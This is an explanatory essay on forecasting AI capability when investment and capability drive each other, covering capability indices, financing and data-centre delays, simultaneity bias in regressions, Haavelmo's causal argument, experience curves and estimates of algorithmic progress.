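# Forecasting AI Capability When Investment and Capability Feed Back on Each Other

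## How AI spending and AI capability drive each other

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability start from spending. Money buys the specialised chips, electricity, data and researchers that AI models need, and models built with more of these have generally performed better. A forecaster can fit past performance to past spending, assume a path for future spending, and calculate the performance that should follow. But spending also depends on how good the models are. When a new model performs well, customers pay for it and investors fund a larger successor. This feedback complicates the forecast because later spending depends on the earlier capability that the forecaster is trying to predict.

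Capability here means how well AI systems perform on a stated index. Investment, or spending, means money committed to AI research, model training or data centres (buildings that house the chips). These are different sums, so it matters which of them a figure covers. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use or have available to train, test or run AI models.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The estimates they collected for model development as a whole range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. Gains from compute and algorithms multiply. If a developer has five times as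 much compute and needs only a third as much for a given result, it can achieve what would have taken fifteen times its original compute with the old methods.

### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, stops being informative once models score near 100% on it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, the ECI stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale by comparing models that took several of the same tests. The approach follows *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula:

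expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, with no assumption about compute or release dates, so it does not build in any relation between the ECI and spending.

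METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and describes its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of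 roughly that length it always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record (growth of about 3.6 times a year) and 130.8 days from 2023 on (about 6.9 times a year).

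### Log scales, growth rates and elasticities

Suppose a developer quadruples its yearly spending from $10 billion to $40 billion, and its capability, measured by the time horizon of its best model, doubles from 2 hours to 4. In base-10 logarithms, spending (in billions) rises from 1.00 to 1.60 and the horizon (in hours) from 0.30 to 0.60. If the same growth continues for another year, to $160 billion and 8 hours, each log rises by the same amount again, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on a log scale.

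An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. Here it equals the ratio of the log changes, 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, provided that the extra spending caused the whole improvement. One per cent more spending then raises capability by half a per cent. For large changes, this rule holds only in logs. In the example, spending rose by 300%, but the horizon rose by 100%, not 150%.

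The ECI needs slightly different treatment because it already behaves like a logarithm. One ECI point adds a fixed amount to the log of the odds of success on a given benchmark. The index's zero is arbitrary, so a percentage change in an ECI score is meaningless. A sensible measure is the number of points that each doubling of spending adds.

An elasticity can also describe the effect of capability on spending. Suppose 1 per cent more capability leads companies and investors to spend 0.8 per cent more, and an outside event, such as a tax break for data centres, raises spending by 1 per cent. Capability rises by 0.5 per cent, which raises spending by a further 0.4 per cent, which raises capability by another 0.2 per cent, and so on. Each round is 0.4 times the one before, so spending rises by a total of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67 per cent, and capability by about 0.83 per cent. Both elasticities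 are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other values. The calculation leaves out how long each round takes, which in the real industry is a long time.

### The path of a dollar

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the buildout. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of it for Google-designed AI chips, which Anthropic leases. They release that money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. The last payment can therefore come a year after the commitment is announced.

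The money next has to become working chips, and the delay depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, has these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Approximate investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
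| A very large data centre with its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of waiting, with exceptions such as the first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI concluded that longer waits would slow the growth of compute, because investors would take longer to see what their last round of money had earned. Spending had not slowed by 2026. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that it committed about $50 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's argument could still hold, because companies commit money before data centres are built, and any shortage of finished data centres would show up later.

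Developers use most of their research compute for experiments and for training that does not directly produce a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A final run takes months. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that running for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. Developers can move chips they already own from other work into training, so a model's training compute can jump without any new purchase that year.

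AI companies can hold a finished model for months before selling it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's internal research described three unreleased models, whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October. The oldest had therefore waited about three months or more. Public testing adds a short delay, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and METR skips some models entirely. People inside a company can therefore know of a gain in capability, and plan spending around it, about three months before it appears in any public index.

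Revenue can rise soon after a model release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) suggest, as one possible explanation, that coding agents (models that write and run software with little supervision) had crossed a threshold of usefulness at about that time. They also expect that continued adoption would keep revenue growing for a while even if models stopped improving, so a given quarter's revenue reflects several generations of models.

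Together, these delays mean that one circuit of the feedback loop takes roughly one and a half to two years if the data centre already exists: half a year to obtain chips, six to nine months of training, about three months between training and release, and three to six months for revenue to respond. If the developer must first build the data centre, the circuit takes roughly two to three and a half years.

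A better AI model can attract funding long before it earns any revenue, because investors act on the revenue they expect. How strongly they respond to a model's release is a separate empirical question. Lenders put together much of Anthropic's financing in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, relying on expected revenue and support from established companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, the largest portion of which pays 5.75%. Lenders supplied a further $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's later revenue growth made lenders more confident about financing the next round.

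### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent figures on compute come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. The figure for training compute is older and comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives the expected capital spending of the hyperscalers, the few companies (such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet) that own the largest data centres.

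| Quantity | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading model | 4.8× a year since 2020 | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | doubling every 7 months since August 2024 | June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending by developers | Anthropic 4× a year, OpenAI 3× | November 2026 | Epoch AI |
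| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | $30 billion to $105 billion since the start of 2026 | August 2026 | You and Bye |
| Hyperscalers' AI capital spending | nearly $700 billion expected in 2026 | April 2026 | Axios |

Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. The revenue total also mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its own share.

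The choice of spending series matters even more. Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If a tenth of that went to the final training runs for their best-known models, the same share as in OpenAI's research compute in 2024, those runs used 2–3% of the world total. Hyperscalers' capital spending is therefore a poor proxy for spending on improving leading models. It does respond to expectations, increasingly those of outside lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* notes the organization's June 2026 projection that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise equity or draw down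 their reserves to keep building.

### The loop through AI research

More capable AI can also speed up AI progress without new funding. AI models write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, which in turn produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this research loop from the funding loop, in which capability raises revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute raises capability. The research loop works through algorithmic progress, so it raises capability even if the amount of training compute stays fixed. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and they calculate that the research loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

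The best evidence on the research loop comes from one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted some of the detail. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. The company's own indicators are cruder.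 In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR's finding concerns only the speed-up, and much of the growth already under way may still have depended on purchased compute. Both loops were running at Anthropic in the same months, as its revenue and compute spending multiplied and its models took over more of the research. The loops also use the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. This use applies computing capacity bought through the funding loop to the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets goes to running models this way.

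## Why regressing capability on spending gives the wrong answer

With several years of figures for spending and capability, a forecaster can plot capability against spending and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope mixes the effect of spending on capability with the effect of capability on spending, since in some years both were high because good models attracted the money. Economists call this problem simultaneity, which means that two variables each cause the other within one period of the data, such as a year.

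### A worked example

The invented elasticities of the tax-break example make a good test, because there the right answer is known. Let C be capability and S be spending, both in logs and both measured as deviations from their trends:

C = 0.5 × S + u

S = 0.8 × C + v

Here u stands for all influences on capability other than spending, such as a better training method, and v for all influences on spending other than capability, such as a change in interest rates. The two shocks are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. For now, both equations hold within the same year.

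Putting the second equation into the first gives C = 0.4C + 0.5v + u. Solving for each variable then gives:

C = (u + 0.5v) / 0.6

S = (0.8u + v) / 0.6

Spending therefore depends on u, the shock in the equation the forecaster wants to estimate. This makes spending endogenous, meaning correlated with that shock. Least squares recovers the true effect only if spending is exogenous, meaning unrelated to the shock.

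The least-squares slope is the covariance of C and S divided by the variance of S. The covariance is (0.8 + 0.5) / 0.36 and the variance is (0.64 + 1) / 0.36, so:

slope = (0.8 + 0.5) / (0.64 + 1) = 0.79

The true effect is 0.5, but a longer record would only make the regression's estimate of 0.79 more precise. Following each shock separately through the two equations shows why the estimate is too high.

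| Shock of one unit | Change in spending | Change in capability | Capability per unit of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shock (u) | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Funding shock (v) | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Only the ratio of capability change to spending change after a funding shock measures the effect of spending on capability. After a capability shock, the ratio is 1.25, which is the reciprocal of the investors' response of 0.8. The fitted slope is an average of the two ratios, each weighted by the share of the variation in spending that its shock produces, which is 39% for capability shocks and 61% for funding shocks.

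The size of the error therefore depends on which shocks dominate. If the variance of u were 0.1 instead of 1, the slope would be 0.55, which is close enough to the true effect for many purposes. Fisher, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, defends least squares in such cases because its estimates vary less from sample to sample than those of other methods. If the variance of u were 10, the slope would be 1.15. If spending had no effect on capability, the slope would still be 0.49 with the variance of u at 1. AI does not look like a case where the error is small, since that would require most of the movement in spending around its trend to be unrelated to how good the models were.

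In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) relate AI progress to computing capital and the number of researchers. They point out that managers adjust both inputs when they learn that research has become more productive, which makes least squares unreliable, so they take the elasticity from industry accounts instead. In American research and development services, pay makes up about 80% of value added, which leaves 20% for capital. In competitive markets with constant returns to scale, an input's share of income equals its elasticity, so 1% more computing capital should yield 0.2% more research output. This method avoids the feedback problem, but the answer depends on those assumptions, and the share describes a whole industry in which AI developers are a small part. Douglas and Verstyuk say that 0.2 could be an upper bound, because the calculation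 counts everything not paid to labour as capital's share.

### Common causes and measurement errors

A regression can also go wrong when capability doesn't affect spending, if a third factor raises both. For example, a company might hire a celebrated research team, which improves its models and also impresses investors. If the factor adds one unit to each variable, and the factor and the other shocks each have a variance of 1, the estimated slope is 1.0 instead of 0.5.

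In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use 27 yearly observations from four AI companies to estimate how easily developers can substitute compute for researchers. They compare compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. They note that a general advance in researchers' productivity could raise wages and also let each researcher use more compute. The estimated response to prices would then include the effect of this common cause. They also list simultaneity as a limitation.

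A forecaster who can measure a common cause can add it to the regression, and the slope returns to 0.5. When spending and capability affect each other, the missing variable is all of u. Measuring part of it, such as the number of researchers, reduces the bias, but the unmeasured part still affects spending.

Random errors in recorded spending usually push the slope the other way, toward zero. If their variance is a quarter of the variance of true spending, a true slope of 0.5 appears as 0.4. Random errors in the capability index only scatter the points more widely around the line. In the worked example, spending errors with a variance of 2.67 would lower the slope from 0.79 to exactly 0.5. AI spending figures are rough enough for this to matter, so a plausible slope is not evidence that the data are free of either problem.

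In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, presented in 1954, Haavelmo (2015) is more concerned with data that come from the wrong experiment than with measurement error. He calls measurement error one of the simplest ways data can differ from what a theory describes. A theory of demand describes what buyers do when someone sets the price, but in most market data nobody set it. Similarly, the equation for C describes what happens to capability at a given level of spending, but in the historical record companies and investors chose their spending partly based on capability.

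### Three forecasts from the same equations

Suppose a forecaster learns only that spending this year is one unit above trend. The best forecast is that capability is 0.79 above trend. The extra spending causes 0.50 of this. The forecast includes the other 0.29 because high spending suggests that something else has also raised capability and that investors have noticed. A trend forecast should use the full 0.79, because it assumes that developers and investors will keep behaving as they have.

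Now suppose a government fixes spending one unit above trend. Spending no longer responds to anything, so the equation for S does not apply. Capability rises by only 0.5, because high spending is no longer a sign of good news about capability.

A compute cap is a decree of this kind. If a cap holds spending one unit below trend, capability should fall by 0.5. The regression predicts a fall of 0.79, which overstates the loss by more than half. The regression also makes the forecast look too certain. The errors around the fitted line have a variance of 0.61, but under the cap the variance is 1, because spending no longer carries any information about u. A real cap would restrict only spending on compute. If developers could spend the difference on researchers, the forecaster would need to know the effect of each kind of spending separately.

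If a new subsidy adds one unit to spending, feedback brings the total rise in spending to 1.67 units, as in the tax-break example. Capability rises by 0.83, which is the full rise in spending multiplied by the true effect of 0.5. Multiplying the subsidy alone by 0.5 gives 0.5, which is too low because it leaves out the later rounds of feedback. Multiplying the full rise in spending by the regression slope gives 1.32, which is far too high. After any funding shock, capability changes by half a unit for each unit change in spending, so a forecaster who can isolate such shocks can recover the true effect. This is the idea behind instrumental variables.

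A spending path alone does not determine which of these numbers to use. A doubling of spending next year could be an observed boom, a government programme with a fixed budget or the result of a tax cut, and each implies a different forecast for capability.

### Haavelmo's argument and the case for plain prediction

Haavelmo published the general result in 1943, in an article called *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*. He received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1989. Bjerkholt (2010), in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, reprints its equations. They begin with the same pair as the worked example, with a for the effect of spending, b for the response of spending to capability, and σ² for the variance of each shock:

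slope = (b × σ²ᵤ + a × σ²ᵥ) / (b² × σ²ᵤ + σ²ᵥ)

Haavelmo's main application was to national income. Households consume more when their income rises, but consumption is part of national income, so an increase in consumption also raises income. Regressing consumption on income therefore does not give the effect of income on consumption.

This raised the question of what a means, and what the equation C = aS + u is for, if the equation does not give the best prediction of C from S. Haavelmo answered with an example from government planning, in which the government varies its own spending to hold national income at a chosen level, whatever households and firms do. Income then no longer depends on consumption, but households still respond to income as before, so the planner can predict consumption from the original equation without the error term.

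*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the modern method for calculating the effect of an intervention to this passage. The analyst replaces the equation for the variable that someone now controls with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Pearl writes E(C | S) for the capability to expect when spending is observed, and E(C | do(S)) for the capability to expect when someone sets it. Their slopes in the worked example are 0.79 and 0.5, respectively. Calculating one from the other requires assumptions about what causes what, however much data on C and S is available.

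Plain regression has a good defense, which is that prediction alone doesn't require a causal estimate. Haavelmo largely agreed. In May 1943 Jakob Marschak, the new research director of the Cowles Commission, an economics research group in Chicago, asked Haavelmo by letter whether prediction equations could be fitted by least squares. According to Bjerkholt, Haavelmo replied that they could, with some reservations, provided that the error term was uncorrelated with the variables on the right-hand side. The line C = 0.79S + error meets that condition because least squares chooses the slope that makes the error uncorrelated with S. In the causal equation C = 0.5S + u, however, u is correlated with S.

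In the worked example, while the spending rule stays the same, predictions that use the slope of 0.79 have an average squared error of 0.61, and predictions that use the true effect of 0.5 have an average squared error of 1. Replacing 0.79 with 0.5 would therefore make a pure trend forecast less accurate, even though 0.5 is the correct causal effect.

Marschak compared the two uses to meteorology, which predicts events that nobody controls, and engineering, which requires knowing what will happen if someone changes the system. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Bjerkholt quotes, observed in 1945 that predicting the effects of a policy means altering one or more of the relations that governed the past. The slope of 0.79 depends partly on the investors' response of 0.8, so it would change if investors became more cautious, even if the technology stayed the same. Using the slope to forecast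 AI progress under business as usual is therefore sound, but that doesn't justify using it to predict the effects of a compute cap, a nationalised AI programme or any other change in how spending is decided.

### When the feedback arrives late

So far, we have assumed that spending and capability respond to each other within the same year. But investors cannot react to a model's performance before they have some idea of it, and data centres take time to build. In the 1950s, the Swedish statistician Herman Wold made a general form of this objection to Haavelmo's approach. He argued that because causes come before their effects, a realistic model should be a chain of causes in time, and that least squares can estimate its links.

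To test this, let spending respond to last year's capability:

Cₜ = 0.5 × Sₜ + uₜ

Sₜ = 0.8 × Cₜ₋₁ + vₜ

If each year's shocks are unrelated to those of earlier years, Wold's objection is correct, because this year's spending depends on last year's u but is unrelated to this year's. The slope is 0.5 in a large sample, though it is still biased in small ones.

The result changes if shocks persist. Suppose a fraction ρ of each shock carries over to the next year, and new shocks keep the variance of u and v at 1. Last year's u then affects this year's spending and also predicts this year's u. The covariance between spending and the capability shock becomes 0.8ρ / (1 − 0.4ρ), which is zero only if ρ is zero. With ρ = 0.5 the slope is 0.67, and with ρ = 0.9 it is 0.77, almost as high as with no delay. If ρ is 0.9 for capability shocks and zero for funding shocks, the slope reaches 0.90, because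 capability shocks then account for more of the variation in spending.

Shocks are likely to persist in AI because a better training method remains in use after the year of its discovery, and later methods build on it. If the shocks follow exactly the pattern above, adding last year's capability and spending to the regression restores the slope of 0.5, because the remaining part of u is then new this year. With a more complicated pattern, those additions may not be enough. *The Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models with Lagged Endogenous Variables* (Fair, 1970) compares several methods for models that combine simultaneity, delayed responses and persistent shocks. The methods differ in how many instrumental variables they use.

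Haavelmo also answered Wold with a 1954 example in which sellers set a price partly by looking at the previous one, and buyers then respond to it, so the causes form a proper chain. But newspaper reports of a threatened war influence both the price and the demand. The price is then correlated with the error in the demand equation, however carefully the analyst has arranged the delays. In AI, a promising result known inside a company could similarly affect both its fundraising and its next model. Such a common cause can exist alongside delayed feedback.

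The length of the recording period matters too. *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models* (1967) starts from the view that all reactions take some time, but that economic data are mostly totals or averages over longer periods. Suppose that spending responds to capability after three months, the shocks in each quarter are independent, and the forecaster has only yearly averages. A capability shock in January raises spending from April onwards, and both changes go into the same yearly figures. In the worked example, the slope in the yearly data is 0.73 with this three-month delay and 0.77 with a one-month delay. It approaches 0.79 as the delay shrinks further, even though the two variables never affect each other simultaneously.

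The 1967 paper also shows that simultaneous equations are a fair approximation to a rapid sequence of reactions only if the reactions settle down within the recording period. In the worked example, this requires the product of the two elasticities to be below 1, and it is 0.4. If it were above 1, each round of spending and improvement would be larger than the last, and the solution with 1.67 and 0.83 would not describe a possible outcome.

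Wold moved some way towards this view. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) give simultaneous equations a causal meaning by treating them as an approximation to an underlying causal chain, or as a description of the state in which that chain settles. Economists continued to disagree about how to estimate such equations. In *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, Strotz (1960) argued that a model that ignores even a very short delay needs a different estimation method from the usual one for simultaneous equations, though he described his analysis as exploratory. Fisher considered the point unsettled because another economist, Gorman, had suggested that natural assumptions about the shocks lead back to the usual methods. He was more certain that Wold's original defence of least squares, that causes act in sequence, fails if the data are averages over a much longer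 period than the reactions take.

For AI, whether yearly data are safe to use depends on which spending figure the forecaster chooses. Spending on rented compute can respond to capability within the same year, as in the worked example, because developers can rent chips almost at once and need not wait for a model's release or its revenue. A full circuit of the funding loop takes at least a year and a half, but much of that time passes between committing money and getting a better model.

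Commitments to build data centres can respond just as fast, but they affect capability only later, so a forecaster should compare capability with commitments made a year or two earlier. Those commitments already reflected capability at the time. If a research advance from that period is still improving models today, the regression will attribute part of the advance's effect to the spending.

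## Telling the effect of spending from the passage of time

Even if spending on AI never responded to capability, a forecaster could fail to measure the effect of spending, because AI also improves for reasons unrelated to how much a given developer spends. For example, universities publish better training methods and programmers share better software. If spending has grown at a steady rate, it has risen in step with these other improvements, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

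Let C and S again be the logs of capability and spending, this time in full and not as deviations from trend, and let t be the year:

C = a × S + g × t + u

Here a is the elasticity of capability with respect to spending, and g is the progress that would come each year at constant spending. If spending grows at a steady rate r, then S is r × t plus a constant, and so:

C = (a × r + g) × t + constant + u

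We can estimate only the sum a × r + g from the record. More years of data make that estimate more precise but do not help separate its two terms. The worked example avoided this problem because it left out the trends and gave spending its own shocks. Without such shocks, spending never departs from its trend, so there is no variation to which a slope can be fitted.

Take the developer that quadruples its spending every year while its time horizon doubles. Three explanations fit this record equally well:

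| Elasticity | Yearly progress at constant spending | Horizon after 5 years if spending quadruples yearly | If spending doubles yearly | If spending stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 32× | 5.7× | 1× |
| 0.25 | 1.41× | 32× | 13.5× | 5.7× |
| 0 | 2× | 32× | 32× | 32× |

For a trend forecast, any row will do. For a forecast of what happens when spending slows, the choice of row matters more than anything else. (Trends also bring a separate danger, spurious regression, in which unrelated series appear to be closely linked.)

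### Wright's law and Moore's law

Researchers who study manufacturing costs have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled, a relation now called Wright's law or the experience curve. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but forecasters also use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year.

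Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write the two laws in terms of yearly changes. Let y be the log of unit cost and x the log of cumulative production, which they call experience:

Wright's law: change in y = ω × change in x

Moore's law: change in y = μ

If experience grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law gives a yearly change of ω × r. This is Moore's law with μ = ω × r, so the two laws give the same curve, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. For example, the price of solar panels fell by 0.121 log units a year while experience grew by 0.318, a ratio of −0.38. Fitting Wright's law directly also gives −0.38, or a 23% fall in price with each doubling of experience. This match isn't evidence that experience caused the fall, because any steady decline in price would have produced it.

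In AI, the nearest equivalent of unit cost is the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the equivalent of experience is accumulated spending or compute. Using accumulated totals makes it harder to separate the effect of spending from the passage of time, because adding up many years smooths out the fluctuations that a forecaster needs. For ethylene, a basic industrial chemical, the standard deviation of the growth rate was about 5 percentage points for yearly production but half a point for cumulative production.

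### Fifty-one technologies

Lafond and colleagues tested how much the choice of law matters for prediction. They collected cost and production records for 51 products, including chemicals, computer memory, beer and wind turbines, and made hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years that use only earlier data. For every six-year stretch of a record, they fitted both laws to the five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

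Wright's law had an advantage in this comparison because its forecasts used the true future production figures, yet it was only slightly more accurate. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The formulas for the expected squared error help to explain why. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past changes:

Moore's law: K² × (τ + τ² / m)

Wright's law: σ² × (τ + (τ² / m) × F² / (s² + P²))

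K² and σ² are the variances of the yearly shocks to cost under each law. P and F are the average growth rates of experience in the past and in the forecast period, and s² is the variance of the past growth rates. The first term in each bracket comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope. If experience always grows at the same rate, s is zero, F equals P, and the brackets are identical. With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, both then equal 30.

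If past growth had fluctuated with a standard deviation as large as its average, the bracket for Wright's law would fall to 20, because more variation in growth gives a better estimate of the slope. If growth had been perfectly steady and then doubled, the bracket would rise to 90. A forecast for an unprecedented surge in spending is therefore much less certain than one that assumes the trend continues, even if Wright's law is exactly right.

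The hindcasts are a limited guide to AI. The products came from published experience curves, which probably favours technologies that fit Wright's law well. Lafond and colleagues also left aside the possibility that falling prices increase production. They conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate under business as usual, but that the two laws can have sharply different implications for policy. A government can speed up the decline in costs by buying more if experience lowers them, but not if only time matters.

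### What wartime production adds

Separating the two explanations requires cases where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not follow a steady trend. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War.

A model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how a regression can overstate the effect of experience on costs. Suppose that costs fall by 5% a year regardless of experience, that 1% more experience lowers them by a further 0.2%, and that demand grows by 10% a year whatever the price. Costs then fall by 7% a year while experience grows by 10%, so a simple regression of cost on experience gives a slope of −0.7 instead of −0.2. If buyers also respond to price, with an elasticity of 1, the slope becomes −0.47. To recover the true slope, it is therefore not enough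 for demand to be independent of price. The regression also needs a time trend, and experience has to depart from that trend.

The war largely met the first condition. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces based their orders on battlefield needs. In 1940, officials had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Cost still had some influence, since efficient producers could hope for repeat orders and the army might prefer the cheaper of two similar aircraft. But factories were running close to capacity, which left little room to choose.

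The second condition held because orders rose steeply and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production drastically by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle fell throughout. Time and experience still had correlations of 0.59 to 0.86 across the wartime data, but these were lower than in most earlier studies.

The main regression for labour hours and contract prices uses monthly changes in logs and pools many products:

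change in cost = α + β × change in experience

Here α is the trend that all products share, and β is the effect of experience. The unit-cost data have only two readings per product, one early and one late, so for these data the estimate comes from comparing products whose experience grew by different amounts and over different lengths of time. Adding the current rate of production made little difference.

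| Data | Effect of 1% more experience on cost | Trend per month | Trend's share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | −0.217% | −2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | −0.055% | −0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of army procurement | −0.106% | −0.4% | 54% |

On average, time and experience each account for about half of the decline. The evidence is strongest for labour hours, but even there the split depends on the method. A regression on levels, which compares each month with the same product's average, gives a trend of only 0.4% a month, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for contract prices narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own trend. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research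 and development, which grew quickly during the war and could have lowered costs too.

AI has had nothing like this experiment. Spending on AI responds to capability, and it has risen without a reversal like the end of wartime orders. The closest equivalent would be a sudden collapse in funding for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis, although the long delays between spending and capability would make the effect harder to detect.

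The even split also can't be assumed to hold for AI, because wartime factories mostly made large quantities of fixed designs, while AI developers keep changing theirs. For a single AI company, progress that comes with time includes what it learns from its competitors, and the same investment boom pays for their research. A company that froze its spending would still benefit from that progress, but the trend would probably slow if the whole industry froze its spending.

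### Separating algorithms from compute

AI does have a different kind of variation: models released in the same year can differ enormously in training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used it to estimate algorithmic progress. They analysed 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, whose compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. They measured performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and fitted this equation:

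L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

L is the loss, N the number of adjustable values in the model, D the amount of training text, and t the time in years. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and A and B are constants. We can estimate α and β, which measure how much N and D matter, by comparing models of the same age but different sizes. Comparing models of similar size but different ages gives p and q, which measure the effect of time. The data needed for a given loss halve every (β / q) × ln 2 years, and the model size needed halves every (α / p) × ln 2 years. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the savings in data and model size multiply.

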